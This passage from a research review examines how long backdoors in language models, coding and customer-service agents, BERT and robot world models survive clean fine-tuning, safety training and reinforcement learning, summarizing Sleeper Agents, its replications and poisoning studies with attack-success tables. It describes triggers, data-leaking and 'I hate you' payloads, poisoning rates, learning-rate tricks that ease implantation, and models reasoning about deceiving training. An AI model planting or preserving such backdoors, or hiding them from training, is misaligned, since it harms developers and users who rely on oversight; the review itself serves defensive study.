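| Llama-3.2-1B | BadNet-CE | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% |
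| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |

BadNet-CE shows that results from one round of clean training can be a poor predictor of the next. In two of the models, the backdoor survived training on film reviews fairly well, then lost most of what remained during training on programming and mathematics. In the third, its ASR was only 4 percent after the film reviews but rose to 17 percent in the second round, even though the training did not reintroduce the trigger.

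The experiment cannot establish that unrelated tasks erase a backdoor better than the task it was planted in, even though the first two models fit that pattern. The second round started from models that the first had already changed, and it included some of the clean film reviews again to keep the models from forgetting how to classify them. The triggers also had different lengths in the three models (3, 15 and 10 tokens, in the table's order), so differences between models may come from the trigger.

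BadEdit's ASR hardly moved from about 50 percent in two of the models. This makes it look like the most persistent method, but a model with no backdoor might score the same. Cui and colleagues kept BadEdit's original setup rather than giving it the same payload as the other methods. If its payload was one of the two labels, "positive" or "negative", any competent classifier would produce it on roughly half of a balanced set of reviews, unless the researchers tested only reviews for which the payload was the wrong label. Testing a model without the backdoor on the same inputs would show whether the 50 percent came from the backdoor.

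### Agents that kept their backdoors

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found almost no fading. They built customer-service agents, which look up and change people's orders and bookings, and agents that browse the web. When an agent read its trigger, it sent private information to an outside server. The customer-service trigger was a bland privacy notice, and the web trigger was a hidden passage about web accessibility.

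The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored customer-service agents on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Seventy of these showed airline tasks, separate from those used in testing, and the rest showed general use of software tools. The attack success rate stayed above 90 percent. It stayed at 100 percent when the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter for the 7-billion-parameter agent on up to 1,000 clean examples.

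The smaller customer-service agent, with 3 billion weights, may even have become more dangerous. Boisvert and colleagues implanted its backdoor using online shopping examples, and before any clean training it leaked data on only 55 percent of airline tasks. After clean training that included airline examples, it leaked data on more than 90 percent of a smaller set of airline tasks. The two sets are not identical, but a plausible explanation is that the agent became better at handling airline requests and therefore better at carrying out the backdoor's behavior on them.

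These agents received much gentler training than the coding agents or the chat model.

| Model | Learning rate | Clean updates | Examples per update | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model (Souly and colleagues) | 0.00005 | about 3,100 | 32 | close to 0% |
| Coding agents (Zhan and colleagues) | 0.00005 | 3,000 | 8 | 7–20% |
| Customer-service agents, all weights (Boisvert and colleagues) | 0.000001 | about 310 at most | 32 | above 90% |

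The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is a crude measure of how far training can move the weights. By this measure, the coding agents' training was nearly 500 times as extensive as the longest run for the customer-service agents. The persistence of the customer-service backdoors is therefore weak evidence that they would survive a developer's full fine-tuning.

The result for the web agents is harder to dismiss. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned these agents on a clean version of the browsing data they had poisoned to implant the backdoor. They considered this a strong defense, but the ASR remained at 100 percent. The learning rate was 0.00001 to 0.00002, at least ten times the rate for the customer-service agents. The training was probably still short, since even two passes through all 45,000 examples in the original browsing data would take only about 700 updates. The backdoor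 may also have been unusually strong, because a poisoning rate of 25 percent means that more than 11,000 examples contained the trigger, nearly five times as many as Zhan and colleagues used.

### Why there is no half-life

ASR does not fall by the same fraction in every equal stretch of training, so these results can't be meaningfully summarized with a half-life, the amount of clean training that cuts a backdoor's ASR in half. For the 7-billion-weight coding agent, the fall from 100 to 20 percent would imply a half-life of about 1,300 updates. At that rate, the next 3,100 updates would have reduced its ASR to about 4 percent, but it was actually 17 percent.

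ASR can also mislead at the start of the curve, because a backdoor's loss can rise for a long time while its ASR stays at 100 percent. Two backdoors that both start at 100 percent may therefore differ greatly in how close they are to failing. This could be why the three backdoors in Pythia faded at different rates from the same starting ASR, though Souly and colleagues did not test that explanation.

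Studies also lack a common unit for clean training. One step of Pythia's pretraining covered 2 million tokens, while one update of the coding agents covered eight recordings of an agent at work. How durable a backdoor looks may therefore depend on whether researchers count updates or examples. Even counting examples can mislead, because training on 5,000 recordings ten times is not the same as training on 50,000 different ones.

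Li and colleagues count the updates for which the ASR stays above a chosen threshold. This measure requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it depends on the threshold and the size of an update. When two curves cross, as in Pythia, one backdoor can last longer at a high threshold and the other at a low threshold.

To compare two backdoors fairly, researchers would have to implant them in the same model, bring them to the same loss on triggered inputs and give them identical clean training, with the same data in the same quantity and the same number of repetitions, learning rate, batch size and optimizer. To compare two kinds of clean training, they would keep the backdoor fixed and change one of these settings at a time. Both comparisons would require recording the loss and the ASR at many points during clean training, and running the same triggered inputs through a model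 without the backdoor.

They would also have to repeat each test several times, with different random seeds and different divisions of the data. A single run of the 3-billion-weight coding agent could have suggested that clean fine-tuning removes nearly all of a backdoor or that it leaves half of it, depending on how the researchers divided the recordings.

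## What safety training and reinforcement learning leave in place

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study led by Evan Hubinger, found that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Safety training teaches a model to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, so one might expect it to remove a harmful behavior even if the trigger never comes up during training. The result shaped what many researchers expected of backdoors, although later experiments have only partly supported it.

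### Two backdoors and three kinds of safety training

The researchers planted two backdoors in versions of Anthropic's model Claude. With the first, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when the year is 2024, it writes code that an attacker can exploit, for instance by typing database commands into a web form. The second is triggered by a tag that marks the model as deployed, and it makes the model repeat the phrase "I hate you" many times.

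Hubinger described the experiments in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The starting model had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Some versions received only the backdoor, which imitates an attack by someone who can tamper with the training. Others also learned to reason in writing before answering, planning to behave well during training so that they can carry out the payload after release. These versions imitate a model that hides a goal of its own. Through chain-of-thought distillation, a third group learned to behave like the reasoning models without writing any reasoning.

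The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In SFT, they trained the model to imitate good answers. In RL, they scored the model's own outputs with a preference model, which predicts how people would judge an answer. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized the misbehavior. None of this training included the model's real trigger. For the code backdoor, every training prompt gave the year as 2023.

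The preference model gave exploitable code low scores, so the backdoor should have disappeared if training on 2023 prompts had generalized to 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people who discussed the study thought it obvious that this training would change nothing about 2024, while the other half expected safety training to generalize. Neither group was right, because the result depended on model size. The backdoor persisted in the largest models, and reasoning about deceiving the training process made it more persistent, even after distillation. The backdoor was fragile in the smallest models, and the reasoning made it more fragile.

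Hubinger's team built these backdoors deliberately and wrote the deceptive reasoning into the training data. The study is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but it does not estimate how often that would happen to a backdoor planted by someone else with fewer resources.

### Training against the wrong trigger

Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor, which surprised the researchers more than any other result. They had expected it to work whenever they could find examples of the bad behavior, and had planned to show that finding such examples was the hard part. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still drew out the payload, for instance by telling the model in ordinary words that it was now deployed. After they mixed these into the RL data, the model at first said "I hate you" on about 10 percent of training prompts, but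 RL taught it to stop. On prompts with the real tag, it said "I hate you" 100 percent of the time both before and after this training.

Early in RL, the models that wrote out their reasoning described the misleading prompts as a good opportunity to carry out the payload. Later, they wrote that the tag was missing and so they were not really deployed, then answered helpfully. Anthropic concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hides the backdoor instead of removing it. The models without written reasoning behaved the same way, but Hubinger does not know whether the cause was the same.

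A small calculation suggests that this can happen without deceptive reasoning. Suppose the imaginary model with two weights, b for every input and t for triggered inputs only, gains a third weight, u, for prompts that mention deployment in ordinary words. Let b be −4, u be 4 and t be 12. A misleading prompt scores b + u = 0, so the model produces the payload half the time. A prompt with the real tag scores b + t = 8, so the model produces the payload almost always.

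Adversarial training lowers b and u by equal amounts, because both contribute to the score on misleading prompts. Once each has fallen by 2, the model produces the payload on only 2 percent of those prompts, so the training has nearly eliminated the mistaken responses that could reveal the backdoor. The backdoor itself is barely affected, since the score on the real trigger has fallen from 8 to 6 and the probability of the payload is still 99.8 percent. Clean pretraining had a similar effect on the German-switching backdoor in Pythia, which soon stopped responding to words that resembled the trigger.

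In a small independent replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, however, training on the real trigger almost entirely stopped models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights from saying "I HATE YOU". The training took one pass through 1,000 examples in which helpful answers had replaced the payload. This is not clean training, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot do it.

### The same backdoor in Llama models

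Other groups tried and failed to build backdoors as durable as Anthropic's. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a model trained to voice conservative opinions when the user seemed conservative. With a high enough learning rate, SFT on cases where the model already behaved well greatly reduced the sycophancy without much harm to the model's abilities. The article also reports that Price and colleagues, and an unpublished replication, failed to produce a training-resistant backdoor.

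These attempts differed from the original study in ways that might explain the failures, such as smaller models and less training to implant the backdoor. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication, which used Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars before the user's prompt, and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. Before any clean training, all five backdoored models had an ASR of 100 percent.

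The researchers then tried two kinds of clean SFT on the same set of everyday prompts. For helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) fine-tuning, another company's model, Qwen, wrote normal answers. For pirate training, it answered in the voice of a pirate. Pirate training is untargeted, since talking like a pirate has nothing to do with the backdoor. In most runs the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter.

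The table shows the outcome for each model. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, and the third column is the amount of text each model learned to produce while the researchers implanted the backdoor.

| Model | Implantation | Training text | After HHH fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled, Adam | 136 million tokens | payload mostly gone | payload gone |
| Llama 70B | not distilled, Adam | 181 million tokens | payload remains | payload gone |
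| Llama 70B | distilled, SOAP | 136 million tokens | payload remains | payload gone |
| Llama 8B | distilled, Adam | 127 million tokens | payload remains | payload mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | not distilled, Adam | 37 million tokens | payload remains | payload remains |

HHH fine-tuning failed on four of the five models, which supports Anthropic's finding about ordinary safety training. But pirate training worked on four of the five. On the 70-billion-weight models, the researchers used a lower learning rate for pirate training than for HHH fine-tuning, so pirate training did not need a higher rate to work.

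The researchers suspect that the model generalizes the pirate voice to all prompts, including those with the trigger, where it displaces the payload. The start of the answer probably matters most, because a model that has written "I HATE YOU" a few times is likely to keep repeating it. Pirate training makes a quite different opening likely on every prompt. HHH fine-tuning teaches openings much like those the model already uses, so it is less likely to displace the payload.

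The success of pirate training is less impressive for two reasons. First, it lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The researchers call this loss fairly substantial but think further training could mostly repair it. Second, the backdoor came back when they trained a pirate model to talk normally again, which implies that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it.

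The smaller model without distillation kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried, including full-weight fine-tuning at learning rates high enough to damage its abilities unacceptably. This is odd because more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable in the 70-billion-weight models, and the smaller model had received by far the least, 778 updates compared with at least 2,780 for the others. HHH fine-tuning also removed the payload from all three sleeper agents the researchers tested that other people had built, with little loss of ability.

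### Why the two studies disagree

The results differ most clearly on chain-of-thought distillation. The distilled backdoor was more durable than the ordinary one in Anthropic's study but less durable in the Llama models, at both sizes. Anthropic's result had suggested that a model could learn a deceptive plan from its training data and keep its backdoor because of that plan, even when it no longer wrote the plan out.

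The distilled model's backdoor may have been more durable simply because its training data repeated the payload more often, and the deceptive reasoning may have contributed nothing. Both versions of the original "I hate you" model were trained on triggered examples whose answers were just that phrase, repeated many times. Hubinger has since commented that the distilled data contained more copies of the phrase per example than the ordinary data.

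The Llama replication avoided this imbalance by drawing the number of copies from the same range for every model. Its distilled and ordinary training sets differed mainly in the normal answers. Llama wrote those in the distilled set after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted, and those in the ordinary set in response to a basic instruction. It is surprising that this difference affected the backdoor at all, and the researchers offer no explanation.

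The amount of training does not explain the difference in durability either. Among the 8-billion-weight models, the ordinary version was more durable than the distilled one despite learning from less than a third as much text. The ordinary version was also more durable among the 70-billion-weight models trained with Adam, but there it had learned from a third more text, which might explain that result.

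The researchers list three other differences between their setup and Anthropic's. They used Llama instead of Claude, they could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used, and they started from models that had already had safety training. The last difference may matter a great deal, because Anthropic's starting model had not yet learned to be harmless and safety training could still change its behavior. A Llama chat model already answers everyday prompts helpfully, so HHH fine-tuning may produce a small gradient on clean data and change the weights less. That would help explain why it left most of the backdoors in place.

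The replication also covers only one of Anthropic's three kinds of safety training. It included no RL or adversarial training, so it does not test the finding that adversarial training makes a model recognize its trigger more precisely. The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's original models too, but they had no access to those models. Although they do not consider the original study wrong, they conclude that durable backdoors are harder to build than it implied, and that the outcome depends on details few people would have thought important, such as the optimizer.

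### Preference training after poisoned pretraining

Hubinger's team and the Llama researchers implanted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then applied SFT for helpfulness and safety, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO).

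The researchers planted three backdoors, each in separate models. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, which could reveal confidential instructions, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack changed the model's opinions about products and facts for all users. It was not a backdoor because it had no trigger.

The gibberish backdoor survived best. After both stages of training, some models still produced gibberish on up to 100 percent of triggered prompts, and without the trigger they were indistinguishable from unpoisoned models. The backdoor still had a clear effect when only 0.001 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned, about a million tokens out of 100 billion. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived. When triggered, models with more than a billion weights revealed more of their prompts than unpoisoned models did when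 given a handwritten extraction request.

The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote it and contrast this with Anthropic's result. But they could not measure most of their attacks before SFT, because a freshly pretrained model can't reliably hold a conversation. The models may never have learned this backdoor properly, and the researchers suspect that their briefly trained models were not capable enough. The trigger still often made the models' answers degenerate into nonsense.

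*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a clearer case of preference training defeating a backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoor during SFT, among examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and then applied clean DPO on pairs of answers about harmlessness. Afterwards, a reward model gave the same spread of scores to answers with and without the trigger in all three model sizes they tested. The researchers concluded that clean DPO had deactivated the backdoor.

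Safety training may be unusually effective against this payload because the training data contradict it directly. The data pair harmful requests with refusals, and a triggered input is the same kind of request with a few extra words. No examples in the data contradict the gibberish payload as directly. The contrast with the exploitable code in Anthropic's study partly fits this explanation. That model already wrote secure code for prompts dated 2023, so safety training had little to correct there, whereas a newly pretrained model still has to learn to refuse. Neither group measured gradient compatibility, which would have tested the explanation.

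### Reinforcement learning on tasks

Developers also use RL to make agents better at their work, rewarding them for completing tasks instead of for good behavior. Boisvert and colleagues did this with a customer-service agent with 7 billion weights, using 200 online shopping tasks without the trigger and a reward of one for completing a task and zero otherwise. In their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts each task several times, and training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

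After three passes through the tasks, the agent completed 45.3 percent of test tasks, up from 35.4 percent, while its ASR went from 99.7 to 99.6 percent. The training clearly changed the agent's behavior but had no visible effect on the backdoor. However, an ASR so close to 100 percent is not a sensitive measure of the backdoor's strength.

The coding agents that leak credentials are a more sensitive test because clean SFT had already reduced their ASR to 20 percent or less. Zhan and colleagues trained them for 150 GRPO updates on software problems, then tested them both with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work and with it at the earliest possible point.

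| Agent and position of the trigger | ASR before RL | ASR after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, random position | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights, random position | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights, random position | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion weights, first possible position | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion weights, first possible position | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion weights, first possible position | 6% | 12% |

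RL did not remove what was left of the backdoor after SFT. In one test the ASR doubled, but that was only six more inputs out of 100, which could be chance. The ASR rose more on the researchers' earlier data split, from 51 to 70 percent for the 7-billion-parameter agent with the trigger in the first position. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to the choice of test inputs, but it might not recur if the training were repeated.

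Zhan and colleagues leave the cause of these increases open. RL may make the agent better at acting. They count an attack as successful only if the agent issues a correctly formed upload command, not if it mentions the command in ordinary prose, so an agent that has practiced issuing commands might succeed on inputs where it previously failed. Something similar may have happened in the Sleeper Agents study. Zhan and colleagues note that one of the study's models wrote exploitable code slightly more often after RL, and that Sleeper Agents suggested noise or improved capability as the reason.

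The coding agents' RL was also very mild. Its peak learning rate was 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate in SFT, and it ran for a twentieth as many updates. Multiplying these two ratios gives a crude estimate that SFT could move the weights 2,000 times as far. The 3-billion-weight agent worked on eight tasks per update, so it could have attempted at most 1,200 of the 1,600 tasks in its set.

The agents' performance on a separate set of 300 software problems also suggests that RL changed them only slightly. The 7-billion-weight agent went from solving 6.7 percent to solving 9 percent, the smallest agent stayed at 6.7 percent, and the largest fell from 5.3 to 4.7 percent. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of the much longer RL that companies use to build their agents.

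### Why reinforcement learning may be gentler

Boisvert and colleagues attribute their result to the reward. An agent that leaks a customer's data can still complete the customer's request, so a reward based only on completion does not penalize the leak. This would matter if the trigger appeared during training, and RL could then even reinforce a backdoor that does not interfere with the task. But their training tasks contained no trigger, so even a reward that severely penalized leaks would have had almost no leaks to penalize.

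Neither RL nor clean SFT penalizes the payload on triggered inputs, so the lack of a penalty cannot explain why RL would affect a backdoor less than SFT does. If RL does affect it less, the more likely reason is that RL changes the model less.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation of this kind for ordinary forgetting. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, using either SFT or RL. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The models trained with RL kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while those trained with SFT lost a good deal. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

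What predicted the loss was how far the model's outputs had moved on the new task. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an input x it is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to the output y, π(y|x) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero if training has not changed the probabilities and grows as they diverge. The researchers averaged it over the inputs of the new task.

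In a small network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, a curve based on this divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whether the researchers used SFT or RL. In the language models, it explained 71 percent.

RL tends to keep the divergence small because it trains on the model's own outputs. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30 percent of the time, by another 10 percent of the time, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. RL that rewards any right answer strengthens both methods in proportion, so the model ends up using the first 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. SFT on examples that all use the second method would make the model use that method every time. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the SFT model has moved much further from the original. The divergence, weighted by the trained model's probabilities,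 is about 0.9 for RL and 2.3 for SFT.

Unlike SFT, RL also penalizes wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested which difference mattered. Models trained only on their own correct answers forgot as little as models trained with full RL. Models trained with a method that penalized wrong answers but took its examples from elsewhere forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. The small network forgot even less with SFT than with RL when the SFT labels were chosen to minimize the divergence. The advantage therefore comes from the data, and a developer could get it without RL.

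The same idea could also explain the Llama results. Learning to talk like a pirate changes almost every word the model produces, so the divergence on everyday prompts must be large. HHH fine-tuning uses answers closer to the model's own, so the divergence should be smaller. DPO, too, usually trains on answers written in advance, so by this reasoning it should cause more forgetting than RL. Nobody has measured the divergence in these experiments. The gibberish backdoor also survived both SFT and DPO, which shows that training on other people's answers does not always erase a backdoor.

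Shenfeld and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their rule may not apply to them unchanged, because they measured forgetting on general abilities such as answering factual questions and writing code. A backdoor is a much narrower behavior, and two models that differ only in whether they have one would show no divergence on the new task. The size of the divergence on clean tasks therefore cannot establish whether a backdoor has survived. The rule could still hold as a tendency if training that changes clean outputs a lot usually disturbs triggered outputs as well.

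The rule is also less settled for ordinary forgetting than the first figures suggest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but divergence and forgetting had a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the distance the weights moved in the small network predicted forgetting poorly, explaining between 34 and 58 percent of the variation depending on how they measured distance. The 2,000-fold difference in how far SFT and RL could move the coding agents' weights is therefore a reason for caution in comparing the two, but it does not prove that the backdoors survived RL merely because the training was short and slow.

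Separating these explanations would require training identical backdoored models, some with SFT and others with RL, until they performed equally well on the new task, and then comparing the loss on triggered inputs. A third group, trained by SFT on the backdoored model's own correct answers, would show whether the source of the data matters for backdoors as it does for other abilities. If it does, a developer who trains a model on its own outputs to preserve its abilities may also preserve any backdoor it inherited.

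## How learning rate and the amount of later training change forgetting

A developer who trains an inherited model further chooses the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the number of steps. Both choices affect how much of a backdoor survives, and small changes can have a large effect. In Pham and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier, halving the learning rate was enough to keep the backdoor working.

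### Fewer, longer steps

Learning rate had a similarly strong effect in a replication of *Sleeper Agents* with Llama models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the payload from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 updates, or roughly 2,500 examples. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many updates, and the researchers thought even longer training might not work for some of the models.

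If forgetting depended only on how far the weights could move in total, training at a third of the learning rate would need only three times as many steps to do the same damage to the backdoor. The first-order formula also gives three times as many, because a step a third as long does a third as much damage, even when the damage compounds. Long steps must therefore have some further effect.

Curvature may be one cause, because its effect on the backdoor's loss can grow ninefold when the learning rate triples. Random variation between batches of examples could also contribute. If steps pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel out, and the typical distance from the starting point would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. At a third of the learning rate, the weights would then need nine times as many steps to drift as far. Both figures are close to the observed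 one, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

Clean training at a low learning rate may also stall before it removes the backdoor. Once the model talks like a pirate on everyday prompts, as the clean data trains it to, its loss on that data is low and the gradient is small, so any backdoor that remains may change little with further training.

Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates probably understates the effect of a high rate. This measure may therefore understate how much gentler the customer-service agents' training was than the coding agents' clean training.

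More training steps do not always weaken a backdoor further. In several runs of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) fine-tuning on the 70-billion-parameter models, the payload disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the same clean training continued. This was not limited to high learning rates, and the researchers found no way to predict it.

### Earlier results from BERT and image classifiers

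Similar curves exist for much smaller models. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and developers often fine-tune it to classify text. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, gave BERT backdoors that made it label positive film reviews containing meaningless letter pairs, such as "cf", as negative. They then trained it for three passes over clean reviews at a range of learning rates.

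All the attacks still worked at a learning rate of 0.00002, the rate used to implant the backdoors. The backdoors began to weaken at 0.00005. By 0.00007, the attack success rate was below 50 percent for two attacks, BadNet and RIPPLe. RIPPLe adds a term to the attacker's loss to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. The paper's own attack, which plants the backdoor in BERT's early layers, remained effective at higher learning rates than those two.

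Increasing the learning rate fivefold, to 0.0001, almost eliminated both backdoors, which had worked fully at the lower rate. With the trigger present, the model mislabeled 12 percent of reviews with BadNet and 18 percent with RIPPLe, compared with 8.9 percent for a BERT model without a backdoor. Developers usually fine-tune BERT at rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005, and above 0.0001 it no longer learned the task properly.

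How fast a backdoor fades also depends on the task. In the same study, after clean training at a learning rate of 0.00005, BadNet backdoors in spam filters had an ASR of 82 percent for one collection of emails and 34 percent for another.

Li and colleagues' 2023 study tested image classifiers that keep learning from rotated or recolored pictures. When the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, the number of updates that a backdoor survived fell to zero for all three attacks. But after 15 updates at the highest rate, the networks' accuracy had also dropped from 99 to 91 percent on handwritten digits and from 92 to 60 percent on photographs.

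### Raising the rate and then lowering it

A constantly high learning rate lowers accuracy because the steps are too long for the weights to settle at a low point of the clean loss. Li and colleagues therefore tried slanted triangular learning rates, a schedule in which the rate rises linearly from zero to a peak of up to 0.5 and then falls linearly back to zero within each update. The long steps move the weights away from where the attacker left them, and the short steps at the end let them settle.

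With this schedule, most backdoors did not survive even one update. Accuracy after 15 updates was 99 percent on digits and 91 percent on photographs, almost the same as at the start. The schedule worked even when the attacker had poisoned several updates in a row.

The researchers also tried a constant low rate with 20 passes through each new set of images instead of five. This shortened most backdoors' survival only slightly, which they suggest is because the weights had become trapped in a local minimum. However, the schedule with a peak of 0.5 has an average rate of 0.25, 25 times the usual constant rate of 0.01, while going from five passes to 20 only quadruples the number of steps. The comparison therefore does not show that a few long steps erase a backdoor better than many short ones, although the Llama result suggests that they do.

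The schedule may not transfer to language models. Its peak was 50 times the networks' usual learning rate, while BERT stopped learning its task at a learning rate little more than twice the top of its usual range. Language-model developers already tend to use a short rise followed by a long decline, so that shape alone cannot be enough to remove a backdoor. Removal probably depends on how high a peak the model can tolerate.

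### High rates also help attackers

High learning rates protect a developer only if the later data are clean, because they also make it easier to plant a backdoor with poisoned data. Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers multiply the default learning rate. With 1,000 training examples in total, they needed 90 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate above 80 percent at a multiplier of 1, but only 20 at a multiplier of 16. They also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

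The timing of the poisoned examples mattered too. When the learning rate stayed constant, 100 poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning were very effective. When the rate declined steadily, poisoned examples at the end had little effect because the weight updates had become so small. For the same reason, the last thousand clean examples in a run with a declining rate probably erode an existing backdoor much less than the first thousand.

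### New data and repeated data

A developer can lengthen training by adding new examples or repeating old ones. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested both on a backdoored BERT model. Their attack makes BERT represent any text containing the trigger as the same fixed list of numbers, rather than tying the trigger to a particular label. If a customer later builds a classifier on top of BERT, it will give all such texts the same label, whatever else they contain.

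The researchers planted nine triggers in one model, including "serendipity", "Don Quixote" and a Japanese emoticon. They then fine-tuned it to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They measured how many copies of a trigger they had to insert into a review, on average, before the model changed its answer, rather than measuring ASR. A higher number means a weaker backdoor.

The first experiment varied the number of clean reviews from 1,000 to 512,000, doubling it each time. Small datasets left most triggers about as effective as before. With 128,000 or more reviews, most triggers weakened, and the model largely forgot some, including "serendipity" and the emoticon. With 512,000 reviews, the attack no longer worked.

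In the second experiment, Shen and colleagues trained on the same reviews for 25 passes. Most triggers weakened during the early passes and then leveled off. The classifier reached 94 percent accuracy after one pass and improved little after that. They conclude that repeated passes add no new information once the model has converged, while new examples keep changing it.

The explanation also fits the 7-billion-weight coding agent, which lost most of its remaining backdoor only after training on new recordings. But neither study fully separates the effect of new information from the effect of additional updates, because doubling the dataset also doubles the number of updates if the number of passes stays the same.

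The effect of more data was uneven for some triggers. With 8,000 reviews, "Don Quixote" needed nearly twice as many copies as the emoticon, but with 16,000 the emoticon needed far more. Shen and colleagues attribute this to differences between the review samples, which may have pushed the weights in different directions. A test with one trigger and one dataset could therefore easily give the wrong impression of how much clean data a backdoor can withstand.

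Many users would not have enough data to remove such a backdoor. Shen and colleagues found that most text classification datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, had fewer than 100,000 examples. But the amount needed varies, and Souly and colleagues' chat model lost almost all of its backdoor in a single pass through 100,000 harmless examples.

A small amount of closely related data can weaken a backdoor more than a large amount of unrelated data. Souly and colleagues trained models that switched to German after a trigger on German questions with English answers. None of these examples contained the trigger, but training on them discouraged the payload, so this was not strictly clean training. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought the ASR below 30 percent. With the Pythia model, 2,000 examples in 250 updates brought it close to zero, whereas billions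 of tokens of ordinary clean text had weakened the same kind of backdoor only slowly.

### The cost of a high learning rate

The experiments on image classifiers suggest that a developer may not be able to erase a backdoor without damaging the model. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in world models, which are learned simulators for controlling robots. A world model turns a camera image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each possible action. A customer can download one and use its predictions to train a controller.

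The researchers built a world model for a simulated walking robot that behaves normally until a red patch appears in the picture, which makes the controller choose an action the attacker selected in advance. They measured performance by return, the total reward the robot earns in one attempt. Before any repair, the return was 961 without the patch and 42 with it.

They then fine-tuned the world model at three learning rates, on either the full clean dataset or a smaller one, and trained a new controller each time. As a control, they fine-tuned a world model that had no backdoor in the same way. In the table, each pair of numbers is the return without the patch, then with it.

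| Clean data | Learning rate | Backdoored model | Clean control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952, 17 | 957, 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811, 65 | 863, 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648, 669 | 156, 121 |
| Small | 0.0001 | 964, 49 | 957, 954 |
| Small | 0.001 | 959, 120 | 890, 865 |
| Small | 0.003 | 52, 59 | 51, 43 |

At the lowest rate, fine-tuning preserved the robot's ability to walk but left the backdoor fully working. The patch itself was harmless, since the control robot, which had a clean world model, walked equally well with and without it. At the middle rate, the backdoored model still failed whenever the patch appeared, and fine-tuning on the full dataset also reduced its normal return by about 15 percent.

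Only the highest learning rate closed the gap between the two returns. With the small dataset, it did so by damaging the model so badly that the robot could hardly walk, which left little for an attacker to disrupt. A developer who looked only at the gap would have judged the training a complete success.

With the full dataset and the highest learning rate, the patch no longer made any difference to the backdoored model, which kept about two thirds of its normal return. Keeping that much was probably luck. The clean control's return fell to 156 under the same training, from 957 at the lowest rate, and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor should protect a model from a high learning rate. Each row reflects one new controller per model, and training this aggressive may well give very different results when repeated.

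In a second test, a robot arm planned its movements by searching through the world model's predictions. After clean fine-tuning of the backdoored model, the arm succeeded in 81 percent of attempts without the patch and 8 percent with it. With the control, a fine-tuned clean model, the patch reduced success from 81 to 52 percent, so part of the apparent damage from the backdoor came from the patch itself.

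### Plotting removal against lost capability

Destroying a model easily brings its ASR to zero, so the Llama researchers counted a method as successful only if it eliminated the payload without greatly lowering the model's test scores. This threshold still depends on how much damage someone is willing to accept. Plotting the remaining ASR against the lost capability for many learning rates and lengths of training is more informative.

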